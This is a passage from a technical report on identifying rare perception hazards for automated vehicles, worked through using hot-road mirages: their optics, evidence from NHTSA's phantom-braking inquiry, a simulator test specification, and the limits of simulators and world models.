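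*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) lists some general weaknesses of the method. The number of combinations grows rapidly as the analysis gets more detailed, there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and the results depend heavily on the analysts' skill. The usual procedure also changes only one thing at a time, and testing every pair of the 289 stereo-vision hazards would take 41,616 combinations. Guide words about light would probably not lead anyone to Koopman's construction worker with a stop sign on a pole, because the light in that scene is normal.

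### Taxonomies, crash records and fleet logs

Researchers have also published taxonomies that sort corner cases into types. Schmidt and colleagues, for example, distinguish an unfamiliar object from a change to the whole image. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) reviews this field, and the work it cites ranges from a dataset of real road corner cases to the detection of people who have fallen over. A taxonomy is probably most useful for checking an existing list. The evaluator files each candidate under a type and looks for types with few or no entries. But the evaluator still has to think of specific objects for a type like "unfamiliar object", and a hazard made entirely of familiar things doesn't obviously fit any type.

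Crash records are useful because the hazards in them are real and did harm. The Japanese association checked its scenarios against German, US and Japanese crash data, but the check covered only traffic situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, and not the sensor problems described above. Records of crashes by human drivers are little help with sensor problems because they won't include hazards that fool only software, such as the artwork on a van. Reports on automated vehicles could include these hazards, but a report that a car "braked suddenly" doesn't show the cause unless the company also releases what the software detected.

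Complaints from owners can reveal problems that never led to a crash, such as a car that keeps braking at the same bridge. Owners rarely know what caused the braking, but if they report the place, date and time of day, an evaluator can return in similar light. These complaints come mainly from drivers of cars with driver assistance, so they may not apply to a robotaxi with different sensors.

A fleet's own logs contain much more detail, but most of it is useless for finding hazards. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, told an industry audience that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Motional built Omnitag to search its video, audio and lidar recordings automatically. Such searches can look for unusual scenes or for moments when two sensors gave conflicting readings.

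Flags that the software raises when it is uncertain are poor at finding confident mistakes. If it classifies a printed picture of a cyclist as a real one with high confidence, it won't flag the moment. An engineer can instead search the recording for objects that the software reported with confidence and that vanished as the car got closer. That would catch many false objects, though a real object that the software never reported is harder to find this way.

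Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, thinks collecting edge cases "doesn't work very well", because there are always new ones in the long tail. He would rather build vehicles that can reason about situations they have never encountered. His company sells driverless technology, so he is not a neutral judge, but his argument is persuasive as advice on training. Developers still need a test list, because they have to test a vehicle on unfamiliar scenes to show that it can reason about them.

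### Hazards invented by people

By September 2015, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had driven more than a million miles but didn't expect to encounter every situation by driving. It set up a team to invent "rare and diabolical situations", according to Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015). The team started with strange things its drivers had seen, made them stranger, and staged them on a private track. In one test, a person came out of a portable toilet beside the road, sometimes slowly and sometimes leaping, while the team varied the car's position, distance and speed. Engineers could then create hundreds or thousands of versions of a scene in a simulator by changing details such as the pedestrian's height and direction.

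Unlike a checklist, this method produces tests that are ready to run. Its weakness is that people invent scenes that seem odd to them, and the yellow clothing in Koopman's example would not seem odd to anyone. A track team will also tend to choose scenes that are easy to build, so it is more likely to use a portable toilet than a layer of hot air.

### Hazards proposed by language models

Language models can generate thousands of possible hazards at very little cost. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes one method, LLMScenario, that scores each generated driving scenario for realism and rarity and returns low-scoring ones to the model with reasons. A scenario can be realistic and rare without being hazardous, so the scenarios need a separate check that they are valid hazards.

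Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) made such a check outside the car industry in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* They gave four models the piping diagram of an industrial process and asked for a complete HAZOP. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, so even at the highest validity rate only about 13 would have been usable. The models included GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, and newer ones may do better. Still, the gap between the two scores suggests that similarity to an expert's hazard list is a poor measure of whether the hazards are valid.

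Newer models also have trouble with cause and effect. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, using a collection of 3,000 cases from real automotive safety projects. Each case described a driving situation in which the car accelerates unintentionally. The models usually identified the right people at risk, scoring close to 1 out of 1, but they never scored above 0.2 for matching the experts' account of how the situation leads to harm. These cases concern a fault in the vehicle, so they are only indirect evidence about illusions.

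Both studies compare models with experts, and for a test list that is only half of what matters. A model that reproduced the experts' list perfectly would add nothing to it. The useful number is how many proposals are valid and also missing from the existing list, and neither study provides it. An evaluator can measure it fairly easily:

1. Finish the human list and freeze it before consulting the model.
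2. Remove proposals that repeat each other or the frozen list.
3. Have reviewers judge the rest without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, with some human proposals mixed in.
4. Run the valid ones and count how many make the vehicle fail.

In an invented example, 200 proposals might shrink to 80 after step 2 and 30 after step 3, and 6 of those might expose a failure. That 3% yield would still be worthwhile, because a reviewer can reject a bad idea in a few minutes and finding six new failures would justify several days' work.

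*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, argues that simply asking a model for a list of hazards produces inconsistent output that is hard to review. In the institute's own workflow, an engineer corrects the model's description of the system before the model proposes hazards. In a trial on a manufacturing task, Fraunhofer IKS found that this kind of workflow gave better hazard suggestions than an ordinary model did, but a less complete list than experts working alone. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) similarly warns that models may miss rare medical-device hazards and repeat others. The evidence therefore favours using a model to extend a human list rather than replace it.

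### Ranking the candidates

This search can easily produce more candidates than a team can test. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its exposure (how often the situation arises), severity, and controllability (whether the people involved can still avoid harm). A robotaxi has no driver to take control, so detectability is a better third factor, meaning the chance that the vehicle detects its mistake in time to slow down, stop or request help. For driver assistance, the evaluator should also consider whether the driver would notice the mistake.

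A simple score multiplies the three:

priority = encounters per million miles × severity × chance that the mistake goes unnoticed.

In this invented example, a severity of 1 means a needless touch of the brakes and 1,000 means a death. The score leaves out the chance that the vehicle makes the mistake, because the test will measure that.

| Candidate | Encounters per million miles | Severity | Chance of going unnoticed | Priority |
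|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag blowing across the road | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Mirage on a fast road | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Low sun hiding a red light | 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Stopped tanker reflecting open road | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 450 |

The tanker comes first when hazards are ranked by priority, but if they were ranked by frequency alone, it would come last and probably never get a test. The list is meant for hazards that ordinary road testing would miss. Common hazards may do more damage in total, which is a reason to start with them, but road testing will find most of them without a list.

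Frequency is also hardest to estimate for the rare hazards that matter most here. If a fleet has never met a reflecting tanker, its logs show zero exposure, so the tanker's priority is also zero. The rule of three gives a better figure. A million miles without an encounter is compatible with a rate of up to 3 per million miles, which would raise the priority to 2,700. The same bound applies to any proposed hazard the fleet has never met, including impossible ones, so reviewers have to remove those first.

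These inputs are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the tanker were ten times rarer than in the table, its priority would drop to 45, behind the mirage and the sun. It is safer to use the score to order the tests than to drop hazards from the list. It is also safer to reserve some tests for hazards that are severe and hard to notice, whatever their estimated frequency.

Language models don't yet help much with the ranking. Wu and colleagues also asked their nine models to assign each case to a risk class. The best score was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Two engineers who reviewed the cases independently had agreed about 90% of the time. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly put 41.0% of safety-relevant cases in the lowest class, up from 14.9%. That class needs no special safety measures,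 so those hazards would be left off a test list.

### How much the list still lacks

Zendel and colleagues set out to create an "exhaustive checklist", but wrote at the end of the same paper that they did not consider it final. By December 2018 it had grown from 947 entries to about 1,500, according to Murschitz's *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (2018). Some of the new entries may only divide up old ones, but nine experts working for a year had still left plenty for others to add. Even if the list had stopped growing, that would not have shown it was complete, since the analysts might have run out of ideas.

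Testers can roughly estimate how many hazards are missing from their list with a method biologists use to count fish by catching, marking and releasing them. Two teams list hazards separately. Suppose the first finds 60, the second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it presumably found about half of all hazards, which puts the total at about 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 are missing.

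The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to think of. In practice, both teams will have read the same papers and will think of glare before they think of tankers. Using a language model trained on those papers as the second team would not make the lists independent either. Shared knowledge makes the lists overlap more, which lowers the estimate. And if there are another hundred hazards that neither team could have imagined, the estimate will still be 100, because the overlap will still be 30.

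## Turning a road mirage into a test case

An evaluator can't yet run "mirage on a fast road" as a test because the entry doesn't specify where the mirage appears, what each sensor records, or how to distinguish a reaction to it from ordinary driving. Optics can supply much of this information. The hazard is common enough to justify the effort, since San Diego State University's *Types of Mirages* describes the hot-road mirage as visible "every sunny day on smooth paving".

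### How hot air bends light

An inferior mirage is an inverted image that appears low over a hot road as a bright patch resembling a puddle. The sun heats the asphalt, which heats the air touching it. Hot air is less dense than cool air and has a slightly lower refractive index, so light entering it from above at a very shallow angle curves back up. A camera receives that light from the direction of the road, although it came from the sky or a distant car.

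Textbook drawings often show the ray curving well above the ground. Hagen, Reyes Bentancor and colleagues (2026), in *Raytracing and quantifying the inferior mirage*, traced the rays by computer and found that nearly all the bending happens within a few centimetres of the surface. They assumed that the air temperature T falls with height y as

T(y) = T_cool + (T_hot − T_cool)·e^(−y/β),

where β sets the depth of the hot layer. A β of 2 cm matched their own measurements, while earlier work on pavement recommended 0.3 to 0.8 cm. Wakid (2019), in *Temperature profile and double images in the inferior mirage*, heated a tray of sand in a laboratory and found a layer only a few millimetres deep, which hardly changed as the sand got hotter.

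This disagreement over depth doesn't affect where the mirage begins. As a ray crosses level layers of air, n·cos θ stays constant, where θ is the ray's angle to the road. The ray turns back up if it becomes level, with cos θ = 1, before it reaches the asphalt. The air touching the road has the lowest index, so the steepest ray that can still turn back has n_cool·cos θ = n_hot. For small angles cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, which gives

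θ ≈ √(2(n_cool − n_hot)/n_cool).

Any steeper ray hits the asphalt, and along that line the camera simply records road.

For green light at sea level, the formula Hagen and colleagues use simplifies to n = 1 + 0.0002778 × 288.15/T, with T in kelvin. The index of air is 1.0002598 at 35 °C and 1.0002403 at 60 °C. The difference is 0.0000195, so θ is √(2 × 0.0000195), or 0.00624 radians (0.36°). The line of sight from a camera at height h meets the road at that angle at a distance of h/θ. For a windscreen camera 1.4 m up, the near edge of the mirage is therefore 1.4/0.00624, or about 225 m, away.

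| Air and road temperature | Limiting angle | Near edge, camera at 1.4 m | Near edge, roof camera at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 °C and 49 °C | 0.18° | 455 m | 650 m |
| 35 °C and 45 °C | 0.23° | 345 m | 495 m |
| 35 °C and 60 °C | 0.36° | 225 m | 320 m |
| 35 °C and 75 °C | 0.44° | 180 m | 260 m |

Hagen and colleagues calculate that a limiting angle of 0.5° requires a temperature difference of more than 50 °C. A camera 1.4 m above a flat road should therefore rarely record a mirage closer than about 160 m. A simulated mirage that starts at 50 m tests the car on something it is very unlikely to encounter on a flat road.

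The formula's prediction of 0.36° is close to one published measurement of 0.34°. It agreed less well with photographs that Hagen and colleagues took in Utsunomiya, Japan, when the air was about 30 °C and the road was 35 °C. From 10 cm above the ground, the formula predicted that the mirage would fill a strip 0.15° tall, but it filled only about a third of that. From 1.1 m, the mirage broke into thin lines. Hagen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the road, which would have to be flat to within much less than 0.15° for a fair comparison.

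Uneven roads may also explain why Wakid, looking from a height of 1 m, saw mirages only when the air at the road was more than 7 °C hotter than the air above. In theory any difference produces a mirage, but with a 6 °C difference it would start more than 300 m away, and few roads stay straight and level that far.

### Stopping distances, crests and dips

At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres per second. If it takes 1 second to react and then brakes hard at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 31.3 + 31.3²/12, or about 113 m, to stop. So even if the software mistakes a mirage 225 m ahead for a wall, the car has about three and a half seconds before it would have to begin that stop.

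But a well-designed system avoids braking that hard when it can. At a gentle 2 metres per second squared, the same stop takes 276 m, so the car would need to start slowing while the mirage was still more than 225 m away. US highway designers allow a driver 2.5 seconds to react and braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, according to Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*. At the same speed, those figures give a stopping distance of 222 m. On a very hot road, the mirage begins at about the distance where a cautious driver would start to brake for a real obstacle.

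On a crest the mirage comes closer, because the road curves down and away from the camera and the line of sight meets it at a shallower angle. If the crest is an arc of radius R and the car is already on it, the line of sight meets the road x metres ahead at an angle of h/x − x/2R. Setting this equal to θ gives

x = R(√(θ² + 2h/R) − θ).

The sharpest crest that US design practice allows at 70 mph has a radius of about 7.5 km. On that crest, with the road at 60 °C and the air at 35 °C, the near edge of the mirage is about 105 m away, less than the 113 m the car needs for a hard stop. Temperature also matters much less than on a flat road. If the road is only 6 °C hotter than the air, the near edge is about 124 m away on the crest, compared with 455 m on the flat.

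The mirage on a crest is nearer than the one on a level road, but it is also much thinner. On a level road, the strip can be 0.36° tall, the same apparent height as a 1.4 m object at its near edge. On the crest, the brow hides the road beyond 145 m, and the strip shrinks to 0.06°, the apparent height of a 10 cm object at 105 m. In a camera that spreads 3,840 pixels across 120°, the strip would be about eleven pixels tall on the level road and two on the crest. Software could mistake the crest mirage for debris, but it would not look much like a stopped car.

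A dip has the opposite effect. With these temperatures, a dip removes the mirage completely if its radius is less than about 72 km, a curve too gentle for most drivers to notice. Where a small bump tilts a patch of road away from the car by just 0.2°, that patch can show a mirage from about 145 m, which is why real mirages often appear as stripes.

These distances depend on several approximations:

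- The air touching the asphalt is as hot as the asphalt, the road is equally hot everywhere, and the wind is light.
- The index formula is for green light at sea-level pressure and ignores humidity. Thinner mountain air would push the mirage slightly further away.
- The light turns at a single point on the surface, as if from a flat mirror. In fact it turns over several metres of road, which matters most on the crest.
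- All the angles are small, the road has no bumps, and the crest is a perfect arc that extends well beyond the car in both directions.

An evaluator should treat 225 m and 105 m as starting distances for testing, and check them with a photograph taken from the height of the vehicle's camera.

### What each sensor would register

The camera would record a bright, sky-coloured strip with upside-down images of anything standing beyond it. Lane markings would stop at its near edge. Hagen and colleagues found that the hot air also deflects light from the asphalt, so the reflection replaces the road in the picture instead of lying over it like a transparent layer. If the camera can't resolve a separate reflection, the road may appear to end early. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Inferior mirage* describes a surface that seems to curve down and stop at "a relatively nearby optical horizon".

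Perception software could therefore mistake the strip for standing water, an obstacle, or the end of free space. It could also misjudge the distance to a real car. If a car is 400 m ahead on the 60 °C road, its lowest 1.1 m also appears upside down, directly beneath the true image. If the software takes the bottom of the combined shape as the point where the tyres touch the road, it will place the car about 225 m away.

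Lidar uses near-infrared light, which hot air bends almost as much as it bends visible light, so a beam aimed into the strip would curve upwards and usually produce no return. A missing return alone doesn't identify a mirage, because bare asphalt 225 m away also sends back very little light at such a shallow angle. But a stopped car within range would normally give a cluster of solid returns, so lidar can help distinguish a mirage from a real obstacle. It is probably most helpful on the crest, where the mirage is closest.

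Radar should register no solid object on an empty road, with or without the mirage. Its beam is also much taller than 0.36°, so any bending in the hot layer would probably make little difference.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that reflections and shadows do not threaten a mature automated driving system, because it also has lidar and radar. This is reasonable for mirages, except in camera-only cars, but too strong for reflections in general. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes tests in which mirrors produced a phantom vehicle in lidar data. The test car, running the open-source driving software Autoware at 8 km/h, stopped for the phantom.

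A camera-only car can tell a mirage from a real puddle by checking whether it gets closer. On a flat road at 70 mph, the car gets 31 m closer to a real puddle every second, while a mirage stays 225 m ahead. But in the camera described above, the near edge of a real puddle would move down the image by only about two pixels in the first second and about eight after three seconds. Waiting three seconds uses up most of the time the car has before it must brake hard.

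The cue is weaker when a car is climbing towards a crest. The table covers a car on a straight slope up to the 7.5 km crest, with the road 25 °C hotter than the air.

| Distance from car to start of crest | Distance from car to near edge of mirage |
|---|---|
| 224 m | 224 m |
| 200 m | 205 m |
| 100 m | 135 m |
| 50 m | 113 m |
| 0 m | 105 m |

While the car advances 224 m, the mirage gets 119 m closer. Software that tracked the mirage's edge as an object would calculate an average speed of about 33 mph for it, which is plausible for a slow lorry. On a flat road, it would calculate 70 mph, the speed of a vehicle keeping pace with the car, and would have no reason to brake.

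Two cameras mounted at different heights offer another cue for telling a mirage from a puddle. A puddle appears in the same place to both cameras, but a mirage starts 225 m away for a camera 1.4 m above the road and 320 m away for one at 2 m.

### What the phantom-braking inquiry found

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car slows sharply for no visible reason. The largest body of field evidence comes from PE22002, an inquiry that NHTSA opened in February 2022 into Tesla's 2021–2022 Model 3 and Model Y. The inquiry covered driver-assistance systems (adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving) in an estimated 695,000 cars.

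NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the inquiry, lists 1,182 complaints to the regulator and 25,731 reports from Tesla. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over 1 to 3 seconds at highway speed, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. Many complaints described fast, sunny roads with shadows on the surface. NHTSA identified no collisions or injuries. On 29 June 2026 it closed the inquiry without action, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but stated that the closure did not rule out a defect.

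The document names shadows as a common condition but does not mention mirages, though a few owners do. One told NHTSA in September 2022 that a Model 3 on Autopilot had braked at full force just over a crest on an empty stretch of Interstate 5. The temperature was 98 °F (37 °C), and there were mirages on the road. The owner added that earlier software, which used radar, had not done this.

A Wisconsin owner complained to NHTSA that their car braked repeatedly after low rises and bridges, with "a small mirage in the distance". The owner estimated the braking force at about half of gravity but did not measure it. A Model Y owner in Kansas told NHTSA that sudden braking was much more common on hot days with mirages, though shadows sometimes seemed to cause it too.

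These accounts match the physics of mirages in some ways. All three describe heat or strong sun, and two involve a crest or a rise, where a car can suddenly get a view of a mirage on the next stretch of road. But other causes are possible, since sunny days also bring hard shadows and a crest hides the road ahead at any temperature.

Other complaints point to different causes:

- In Utah, a Model 3 braked at one spot on a northbound freeway every time, "regardless if it's day, night, clear or wet", its owner told NHTSA in August 2023. A mirage cannot explain braking on a wet night.
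- On a drive from Phoenix to Sacramento, a Model S braked six times, and five of those came as it passed a lorry, according to a complaint to NHTSA.
- A Massachusetts owner told NHTSA in January 2025 that the car had probably mistaken the shadows of bridge girders for an obstacle.

Even the mirage complaints fit the inquiry only loosely. The Wisconsin car was a 2018 model, too old to be included. The Interstate 5 driver heard an emergency-braking alert, and NHTSA treated automatic emergency braking as separate from the suspected defect.

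The removal of radar is a better clue. NHTSA noted that some behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. One would expect this if the cause affected only cameras, but it would fit mirages, shadows or a software weakness equally well.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often phantom braking happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that NHTSA received about 250 complaints in the two weeks after a newspaper article about the problem, compared with 107 in the previous three months. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Tesla's software updates in early 2022 may have helped, but fading publicity would also lower the count.

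The field evidence is a reason to test mirages on crests, but it does not establish that a mirage has ever made a car brake, because there is no record of what the software detected.

### The missing data

Researchers have done little to fill the gap. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues could cite only one detector, which Kumar and colleagues had built in 2019 by combining horizon detection with depth estimates. It marked out a mirage in a video, but Zhang and colleagues noted that its accuracy was hard to check because datasets lacked mirages.

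Newer work on illusions has mostly covered other effects. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tests lane detection against simulated shadows and reflections from sunlight, streetlights and vehicles. *Photorealistic Phantom Roads in Real Scenes* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) uses the term "3D Mirage" for an error unrelated to hot air, in which software that estimates depth from one image adds nonexistent solid structure to a flat surface. A real mirage could conceivably cause the same error, but this would need testing. No public driving dataset with labelled hot-road mirages appears to exist yet.

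A team can collect its own images fairly cheaply with a long, level road, a hot afternoon, a thermometer for the air and the asphalt, and a camera mounted at the same height as the vehicle's. The team should record both temperatures and the measured distance to the mirage's near edge with each image, so that others can compare the distance with the formula.

### The test specification

This specification is for an automated driving system whose operational design domain includes dry motorways in daylight at up to 70 mph. It tests whether a mirage makes the vehicle slow down on an empty road, and whether it delays braking for a real vehicle. The test for delayed braking is needed because engineers could stop false braking by making the software ignore bright strips on hot roads, which could also make it ignore a stopped car in one of those strips.

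The main runs take place in a closed-loop simulator, which must model how light bends near the road surface. The evaluator should first check that the simulator reproduces the distances above, because its accuracy limits the accuracy of all later results.

| Variable | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 25 to 45 °C | Covers warm and very hot days |
| Road temperature above air | 6 to 40 °C | Moves the near edge from about 455 m to 180 m on the flat |
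| Depth of hot layer (β) | 0.3 to 2 cm | Changes the detail of the image but hardly moves the edge |
| Road profile | Flat, or a crest of 7.5 to 15 km radius | Brings the edge in to between about 105 and 130 m on a very hot road |
| Surface bumps | None, or slopes of up to 0.2° | Breaks the mirage into stripes |
| Speed | 45 to 70 mph | Changes the time available to recognise the mirage |
| Sun | 20° to 70° high; ahead, behind or to one side | Changes brightness and contrast |
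| Shadows | None, or from trees or a bridge | Shows whether shadows and mirages cause more trouble together |
| Traffic ahead | None, or a car 400 m ahead at the same speed | Adds an inverted image |

The simulator should use the real height of every camera on the vehicle, so the table does not list camera height. Each run lasts at least 30 seconds, about 940 m at 70 mph, so that the mirage has time to retreat.

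The evaluator draws a combination of values at random and runs it four times:

| | Empty lane | Stopped car in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Light travels straight (control) | Run A | Run C |
| Light bends (mirage) | Run B | Run D |

A and B form a paired test, as do C and D. Switching off the bending of light removes only the mirage and leaves the sun, shadows and road shape unchanged. This matters most on a crest, where a cautious system may slow down anyway because its view ahead is too short. The evaluator should also run A twice. If two identical runs differ by several miles per hour, the pass limits are too tight to give a meaningful result.

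The vehicle should drive the same way in run B as in run A. It may register lower confidence about the road ahead, but it should hold its speed and lane. In run D it should brake for the stopped car as promptly as in run C.

A combination passes if it meets all of these criteria:

1. In run B, the vehicle's speed never falls more than 3 mph below its speed at the same place in run A.
2. In run B, it never brakes more than 1 metre per second squared harder than at the same place in run A. Even the mildest slowdown in the typical Tesla complaints, 10 mph over 3 seconds, works out at 1.5.
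3. Run B contains no emergency braking, swerve, stop or request for help that is absent from run A.
4. In run D, the vehicle starts braking no more than half a second later than in run C, and stops at least 5 m short of the car. Half a second costs about 16 m at 70 mph.

These limits are proposals, and a team can change them, but only before it sees any results. If the software lists the objects it detects, the evaluator should also record every obstacle that appears in run B but not in run A. A phantom obstacle that vanishes before the vehicle reacts is not a failure under these criteria, but it is a warning that a slightly different scene might cause a failure.

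If 300 combinations produce no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the draw. If the fleet will drive mostly on flat desert roads, most of the draws should come from those roads, with a separate batch for crests. After even one failure, engineers should check the recording to find out whether perception or planning went wrong.

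A smaller set of runs on a real road then checks the simulator. Nobody can switch off a real mirage, so the controls are less exact. One control uses the same stretch early in the morning, before the asphalt warms up, although the sun will be lower. Another uses a shallow dip nearby on the same afternoon, where the light and hot asphalt are the same but there is no mirage. Hagen and colleagues filmed a mirage weakening in the airflow from a passing bus, so large vehicles should stay off the road before each run. A soft foam car can stand in for the stopped vehicle if the lidar and radar detect it as they would a real one.

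For a driver-assistance system, the evaluator uses the same runs and the same limits on braking, since a car following behind is in equal danger whoever is supervising. The road tests add a driver who hasn't been told about the mirage, and they take place on a closed track with no one following. The evaluator measures how long the driver takes to override any false braking. In the runs with the foam car, the evaluator also records whether a driver who has just overridden several false alarms overrides the braking for the foam car too.

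## Generating scenarios and searching them for failures

The mirage specification calls for 300 combinations of conditions, each run four times, in a simulator that models how light bends near the road surface. Most driving simulators model light as travelling in straight lines, so an evaluator would have to modify one or create the scene another way. The evaluator has five main options.

### Where to make the scene

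| Setting | What an evaluator can easily vary | Does it reproduce the optics? |
|---|---|---|
| Test track | Props, positions, speeds and timing | Yes, when the weather and sun are right |
| Real car with virtual traffic | Other vehicles, including ones that crash | Yes for the real road, no for the virtual vehicles |
| Game-engine simulator | Almost everything | Only effects that somebody has programmed |
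| Reconstruction from driving logs | Other traffic, and small changes of route | Only effects in the recording, viewed from near the original route |
| Learned world model | Almost everything, including by text prompt | It imitates their appearance, perhaps at the wrong distance or with the wrong lidar data |

Illusions on a test track are genuine because the light is real, but track tests are expensive and risky. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality* points out that staging a dangerous encounter can take several vehicles and professional drivers, and that a mistake by the car can cause a real crash. The evaluator also has to wait for the right conditions, and can test in low sun only while the sun stays low.

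Engineers at the University of Michigan removed the danger by driving a real car among simulated vehicles. At Mcity, a 32-acre mock town in Ann Arbor, roadside radios sent the car the position and speed of every virtual vehicle ten times a second. The car had to stop for a virtual train and avoid a virtual driver running a red light. This tests the car's decisions well, but the messages bypass its cameras, lidar and radar, so virtual vehicles can't be used to test whether an illusion would fool those sensors.

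Mixed-reality testing adds virtual objects to the car's live camera and lidar data. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tried it on a small test car in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. The camera still records the real road, shadows and glare, but an inserted object has only the optical effects that the software gives it. For example, a virtual car on a hot road would have no inverted mirage image beneath it unless someone added one.

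An evaluator using a game-engine simulator such as CARLA, which is open-source and common in research, can change the weather, road and traffic and repeat a run exactly. To show a mirage, the simulator would also have to calculate how light curves through the air. In the method Hagen and colleagues describe, the program follows each ray in small steps, turning it at each step by an amount calculated from the local change in refractive index. They got equivalent results by dividing the air into thin horizontal layers and applying Snell's law, the rule for how light bends between two materials, at each boundary.

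Graphics hardware commonly stores numbers to about seven digits, which leaves only about 160 distinct values to cover the whole change in refractive index between air at 35 °C and at 60 °C. Treating the road as a mirror for any line of sight shallower than the limiting angle would take less computation and put the mirage in about the right place, but would make it too sharp. In the ray tracing by Hagen and colleagues, the mirage was blurred, increasingly so towards the line where it met the direct image.

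Engineers can also rebuild a three-dimensional scene from a recorded drive. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. The rebuilt scene can include a reflection in a shop window if the drive recorded one, but a drive on a cool morning won't record a mirage. Even when the recording contains a mirage, the software may treat the bright patch as a fixed part of the road, so it doesn't recede as the car approaches.

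### Waymo's world model

A world model is a neural network that learns from video to generate what a camera would record next, given what the vehicle does. Waymo (2026) introduced one for driving, the Waymo World Model, on 6 February, a date that comes from Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it in three ways:

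- They can change how the vehicle drives, for example to find out what would have happened if it had not given way.
- They can rearrange the road layout, traffic signals and other road users.
- They can describe a time of day, a type of weather or an entire scene in words.

Waymo's examples of scenes generated by its world model include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant. Waymo says that reconstructions from logs break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, while its world model stays realistic. This is plausible because a generative model can fill in what the cameras never recorded, but Waymo published sample videos without measurements of how closely the output matches real sensor data.

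The lack of measurements is a serious gap for illusions. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* says the underlying model, Genie 3, can simulate water and lighting, but the model learned these from video and does not calculate the path of each ray. It could draw a convincing mirage 50 m ahead, where none should be. Resolution may also be a limit. Genie 3 produces 720p video, which is normally 1,280 pixels wide. If that width covered a 120° view, the level-road mirage would be about four pixels tall and the crest mirage less than one. Waymo has not said what resolution its own version uses.

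The generated lidar data could also be wrong when the footage contains an optical illusion. Waymo can convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. Suppose the footage shows the van with cyclists printed on its back. The world model has to work out from the video alone whether the cyclists are flat or solid, and the illusion makes them look solid. If the model generates solid cyclists, the simulated car will brake for something that a real lidar would have measured as flat. An evaluator can check for this by recording a few illusions with a real camera and lidar together, converting only the video, and comparing the generated lidar data with the real lidar data.

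### A check of simulation against reality

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the same driving tests in four ways: entirely in simulation, with a real car receiving simulated sensor data, in mixed reality, and entirely in the real world. Their car, a small model with a camera and a depth sensor, drove on an indoor track with obstacles. They tested a modular driving system, which used the depth sensor to find obstacles, and an end-to-end system, which used the camera. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

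| Test | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, same layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed failures in the modular system and produced failures in the end-to-end system that did not occur in the real runs. The modular system passed all eight real runs when the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles, so its failures came from perception. The simulated depth data had been too clean to expose them.

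These are small samples. A split as lopsided as four failures against none in eight runs each would arise by chance about one time in 13, though five against none in five runs each would do so only about one time in 126. Driving a model car indoors is also very different from driving on a motorway. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a simulator that nobody has checked.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* reports more encouraging results from tests that copied simulated routes with small robots, using lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. A lane detector averaged 71.1% accuracy in simulation and 69.6% in reality, and a driving model that works with both images and language scored 72.8% and 71.4%.

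But averages can agree when individual results don't. The table above totals 7 failures in 16 real runs and 5 in 16 simulated ones, which look similar even though the simulated result was wrong in every row. An evaluator should compare matching runs one by one. The comparison should also cover the software's output, because a simulated image that looks right to a person may not make the software detect the same false obstacle.

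### Writing the scenarios

A simulator needs a precise script, which can come from recorded driving. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select cases from a very large study of everyday driving, keeping the sample representative while still covering high-risk corner cases. For situations that nobody has recorded, researchers increasingly use language models to turn a description into a script.

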